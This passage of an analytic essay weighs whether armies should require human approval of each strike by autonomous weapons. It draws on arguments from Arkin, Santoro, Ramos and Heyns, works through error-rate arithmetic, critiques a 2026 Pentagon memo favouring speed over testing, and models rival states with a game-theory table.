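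Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted needlessly hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging Iraqi property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines didn't agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

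His point about self-protection is strong. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shadow, while an army can accept losing a robot that waits to be sure. But a person who controls a drone from a distant base isn't in danger either, so she can also wait. Much of this benefit comes from moving people out of danger, which an army can do while still requiring their approval.

The survey is weaker evidence for Arkin's claim, because it measures attitudes and mistreatment, not how often soldiers fire at the wrong target. He also listed problems his research had not yet solved, including how to program the laws of war into a robot, tell combatants from civilians and make responsibility clear. He wrote that it was too early to know whether the project would succeed.

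Heller (2023) is more confident. He calls it "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than soldiers can. He argues that critics of these weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and feels no fear, and that psychological research shows no such person exists. That criticism is fair, but his prediction is open to a similar one, because nobody yet has a record showing that autonomous weapons can tell a fighter from a farmer in a village.

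Even if Arkin and Heller are right, armies might still need human approval. Suppose soldiers choosing targets alone are wrong 5 times in 100, and a machine is wrong twice. If an officer reviews the machine's choices and stops half of its mistakes, only one mistake per 100 choices gets through. She may make the combination less accurate overall, as often happened in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, but if she can only refuse targets, she can't add a wrongful strike. However, she may also refuse real threats, and her review takes time.

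Better accuracy might also lead to more strikes. Heyns (2013) warned the UN Human Rights Council, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, that governments may fight more readily when their own soldiers are safe. If a weapon halved the mistakes per strike but its owner carried out three times as many strikes, total mistakes would rise by half.

### Watching the system instead of each shot

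Many people think human approval matters most when lives are at stake. Santoro (2026), in *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Army's West Point academy, argues that this is where approving each decision works worst. He asks the reader to imagine that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Soldiers then see a white van, which may carry explosives or may be harmless, and look for clues in how it moves, when it appears and how close it is to known threats. His argument has three steps:

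1. If these clues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, programmers can in principle build them into a model.
2. If the soldier is relying on intuition, stress and fatigue make that intuition unreliable.
3. If the situation is too new for the model, one overloaded operator is unlikely to do better.

Any rule for attacking vans will miss some real threats or hit some harmless vans. Santoro thinks senior officials should decide how to balance these errors when they design the system and write its rules, so that the balance doesn't vary from one tired operator to the next. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, and step in if they saw any.

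Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that algorithms may already have made important decisions before an AI system prompts someone to approve a strike.

Santoro's argument is convincing for an operator who has seconds to decide and, in his words, "no more information than the system itself possesses". It is much weaker for planned strikes, which can be high-stakes without being urgent. An officer with a day to check a building can ask for new pictures or call someone who knows the street. She might also know that her own patrol searched this white van an hour ago. Programmers could build such a clue into the model, but they may not have done so.

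Monitoring also finds a fault only after it has done some harm. Suppose a system normally hits a wrong target once in 100 engagements, but an enemy's decoys raise that to once in 10. If operators learn of each mistake at once and stop the system after the third, it will have carried out 30 engagements on average. A bank's payment system with the same error rate may process 30 payments in a second, but the bank can refund the three customers it overcharged.

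### An officer who got it wrong

Six months after Santoro's essay, the institute published a defence of human judgement by a former platoon leader who had made the kind of mistake Santoro describes. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. They had been fighting for twenty hours when radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his.

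Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he doesn't want it to make the decision. In his view, "AI computes; it does not judge". A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he argues that soldiers infer the child's intentions while a computer only compares patterns. He says more data or computing power won't solve this problem.

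His own story is poor evidence that people catch errors, since he was wrong despite being experienced and well supported. Santoro could cite it as an example of how fatigue and misleading reports affect an operator. The story is better evidence that a person can take responsibility at once, without an inquiry into who wrote the software.

Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where he says sensors can easily tell targets apart. This fits the use of automatic guns against missiles. But the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner over the sea, and Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft, so targets can be hard to tell apart even in these places when friendly or civilian traffic is present.

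### When approval doesn't make anyone answer

Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on ‘killer robots’ would not stop ‘human safaris’* (2026) uses a Russian drone attack to show that a human in the loop does not guarantee restraint. On 4 August 2026, the drone chased a street trader through a market in Kherson, in southern Ukraine. He held up a handful of garlic to show its operator that he was selling vegetables, but the drone exploded and wounded him. A UN commission had found in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the area amounted to murder as a crime against humanity.

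People, not software, clearly chose these targets, but it is hard to bring those people before a court. The police can usually arrest a programmer who steals from the bank, but a drone operator protected by his own government may never face a judge, even though his approval makes him responsible.

Approval can also make leaders feel less responsible. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) compares AI to a "moral car wash" that lets leaders see violence as "technically authorized rather than personally owned". An officer who approves a target that the software scored at 94 per cent confidence may feel that the software made the decision, while its programmers may feel that the officer made it.

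Armies could make people answerable without having them approve every shot. Santoro would judge designers, buyers and commanders as military law already judges soldiers, by separating honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. Heyns suggested assigning responsibility before anyone uses the weapon, and requiring a review of the recordings after every lethal use. These measures would work only if governments were willing to punish their own people, but that is also true of a rule requiring an officer's approval.

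### The Pentagon's case for speed

Leaders of the American armed forces see delay as the greater danger. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out their reasoning in a memo from Hegseth dated 9 January. It declares that "speed wins" and makes the same claim as his speech that month, that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". (Alignment usually means how well an AI system does what people intend.)

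The memo orders officials to make new AI models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. The stated aim is to get feedback from operators within days and keep "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt".

There is a good case that delay does more harm in weapons than in some other software. A fault in a bank's interest code stays the same however long the bank takes to fix it. But an enemy who learns how a weapon works will look for ways round it, as people who attack software do. If the enemy learns that an operator needs 12 seconds per missile, it can send more missiles than she can handle. Waiting for tests can also lead to deaths. If the present software misidentifies ten targets a month and a new version would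 misidentify five, six months of testing would allow 30 extra mistakes.

Suppose there is also a one-in-five chance that the new version has a hidden flaw that makes it misidentify 40 targets a month. Deploying it without testing would then lead to 12 mistakes a month on average, which is worse than keeping the old version. The memo and the speech give no figures for either risk.

The memo explicitly takes commercial AI companies as its model, and their quick releases work well when users report faults and engineers can undo them. A soldier may report that a weapon jammed, but the family of someone it killed by mistake probably has no way to tell the programmers. Quick feedback will therefore reveal faults like jamming much sooner than faults that cause mistaken killings.

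The memo is about how quickly software reaches the armed forces and doesn't directly address who approves a strike. But it makes Santoro's proposal riskier, since he would rely on careful design to prevent the errors that operators can't. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for certification before the government awards a contract, so that the armed forces and Congress know when a system is likely to fail. An army that waived such tests and also stopped approving individual strikes would lose both checks.

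Some people in the US Army also disagree with the memo's emphasis. The introduction to the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk".

### If a rival drops the checkpoint first

A government may want to keep human approval but fear that its enemy won't. Suppose two rival states can each keep or drop it. A state that drops it alone gains 5 points from acting faster, and its slower rival loses 8. If both drop it, neither is faster. Any state that drops it also pays for the extra mistakes its weapons make. Its best choice depends on the size of that cost:

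| Cost of the extra mistakes | Best choice if the rival keeps approval | Best choice if the rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Drop it | Drop it |
| 6 | Keep it | Drop it |
| 10 | Keep it | Keep it |

When the loss from mistakes is 3, both states drop approval and lose 3 each, although both would be better off keeping it. An agreement would help them, but each would be tempted to cheat. When the loss is 6, each state will keep approval if it trusts the other to do the same. When the loss is 10, each state should keep approval whatever its rival does.

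The argument from competition for dropping human approval is strongest where a few seconds can determine who wins, as when drones fight drones. It is weak for a planned strike on a building, because dropping approval gains little. It is weakest for nuclear weapons, where the harm from one mistake could outweigh any advantage in speed.

At a cost of 6, a government can give up human approval solely because of what it believes about its rival. Britain's 2025 defence review said that the country's competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". Some evidence supports this kind of worry. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* summarises a New York Times investigation of the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026. The drone's operators sent it to a petrol station, where its software chose a target, probably propane tanks. The drone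 missed them and killed three civilians.

Ukraine has used such weapons too. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. These cases show that both sides have tried attacking without human approval of each target, but not that it gave either side an advantage.

Companies also compete on speed, but a regulator can make every bank in a country follow the same rules, and nobody can do that for states. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says that Russia refused even to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the Geneva conference in November 2026. Heyns warned in 2013 that the first states to get these weapons might not keep their lead, because others would buy or copy them.

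Governments may also underestimate the harm their mistakes do, because much of it falls on foreigners. The bank's customers agreed to its terms, can claim their money back and can move to another bank. Someone who lives near a military target never accepted the risk and can't vote out the government that attacks it. If a government counts only harm to its own people, it may rate the harm from a mistake at 3 when it is really 10, and drop a checkpoint that was worth keeping.

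### Must a person decide to kill?

All of these arguments could change if machines became accurate enough. Heyns raised one that wouldn't. He asked whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if it obeys the law and saves lives on average. If so, he wrote, nothing else could justify such weapons. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Before anyone kills a person, a human being should deliberate about it and accept responsibility for the life lost.
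2. A machine can't do this, because it has no morality and doesn't face death itself.
3. A machine should therefore not have the power to decide who dies, however rarely it makes mistakes.

The argument covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and it remains influential. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, a December 2026 post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

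The objection to a machine deciding to kill, even when it decides correctly, has no equivalent in ordinary software. If a bank's program charges a customer the right interest, the customer has no reason to mind that no person thought about the account. Heyns noted that people accept machines as line judges in sport but not as judges in court, where decisions need value judgements and can change someone's life. Some civilian uses of AI, such as sentencing, come closer, but the machine still isn't deciding to kill.

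Suppose a machine would kill 5 civilians by mistake in 100 strikes, and officers choosing the targets themselves would kill 8. Someone who accepts the dignity argument would still want the officers to decide. Arkin could reply that the three extra victims had dignity too, and that knowing a person had considered the decision first would hardly comfort their families. More accurate figures would give both sides a better estimate of how many more civilians would die if officers decided, but would not settle whether the principle justifies those deaths.

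A more difficult objection is that people already kill without considering each victim. A general who orders an artillery barrage doesn't know who is under it. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the general at least decided to kill people in that place. But so did a commander who sent an autonomous drone there, so defenders need to explain why her decision isn't enough. The dignity argument is more persuasive against a weapon that searches a city for hours than against one that attacks a small area a minute after the commander has looked at it.

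Heyns's argument also makes the delay valuable in itself. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* quotes him saying that taking a life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation". By that standard, an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has hardly done better than a machine, even if the name is correct. Heyns was concerned with cases in which deliberation "may be feasible", so his argument has much less force against a ship's gun that fires at missiles, which have nobody aboard.
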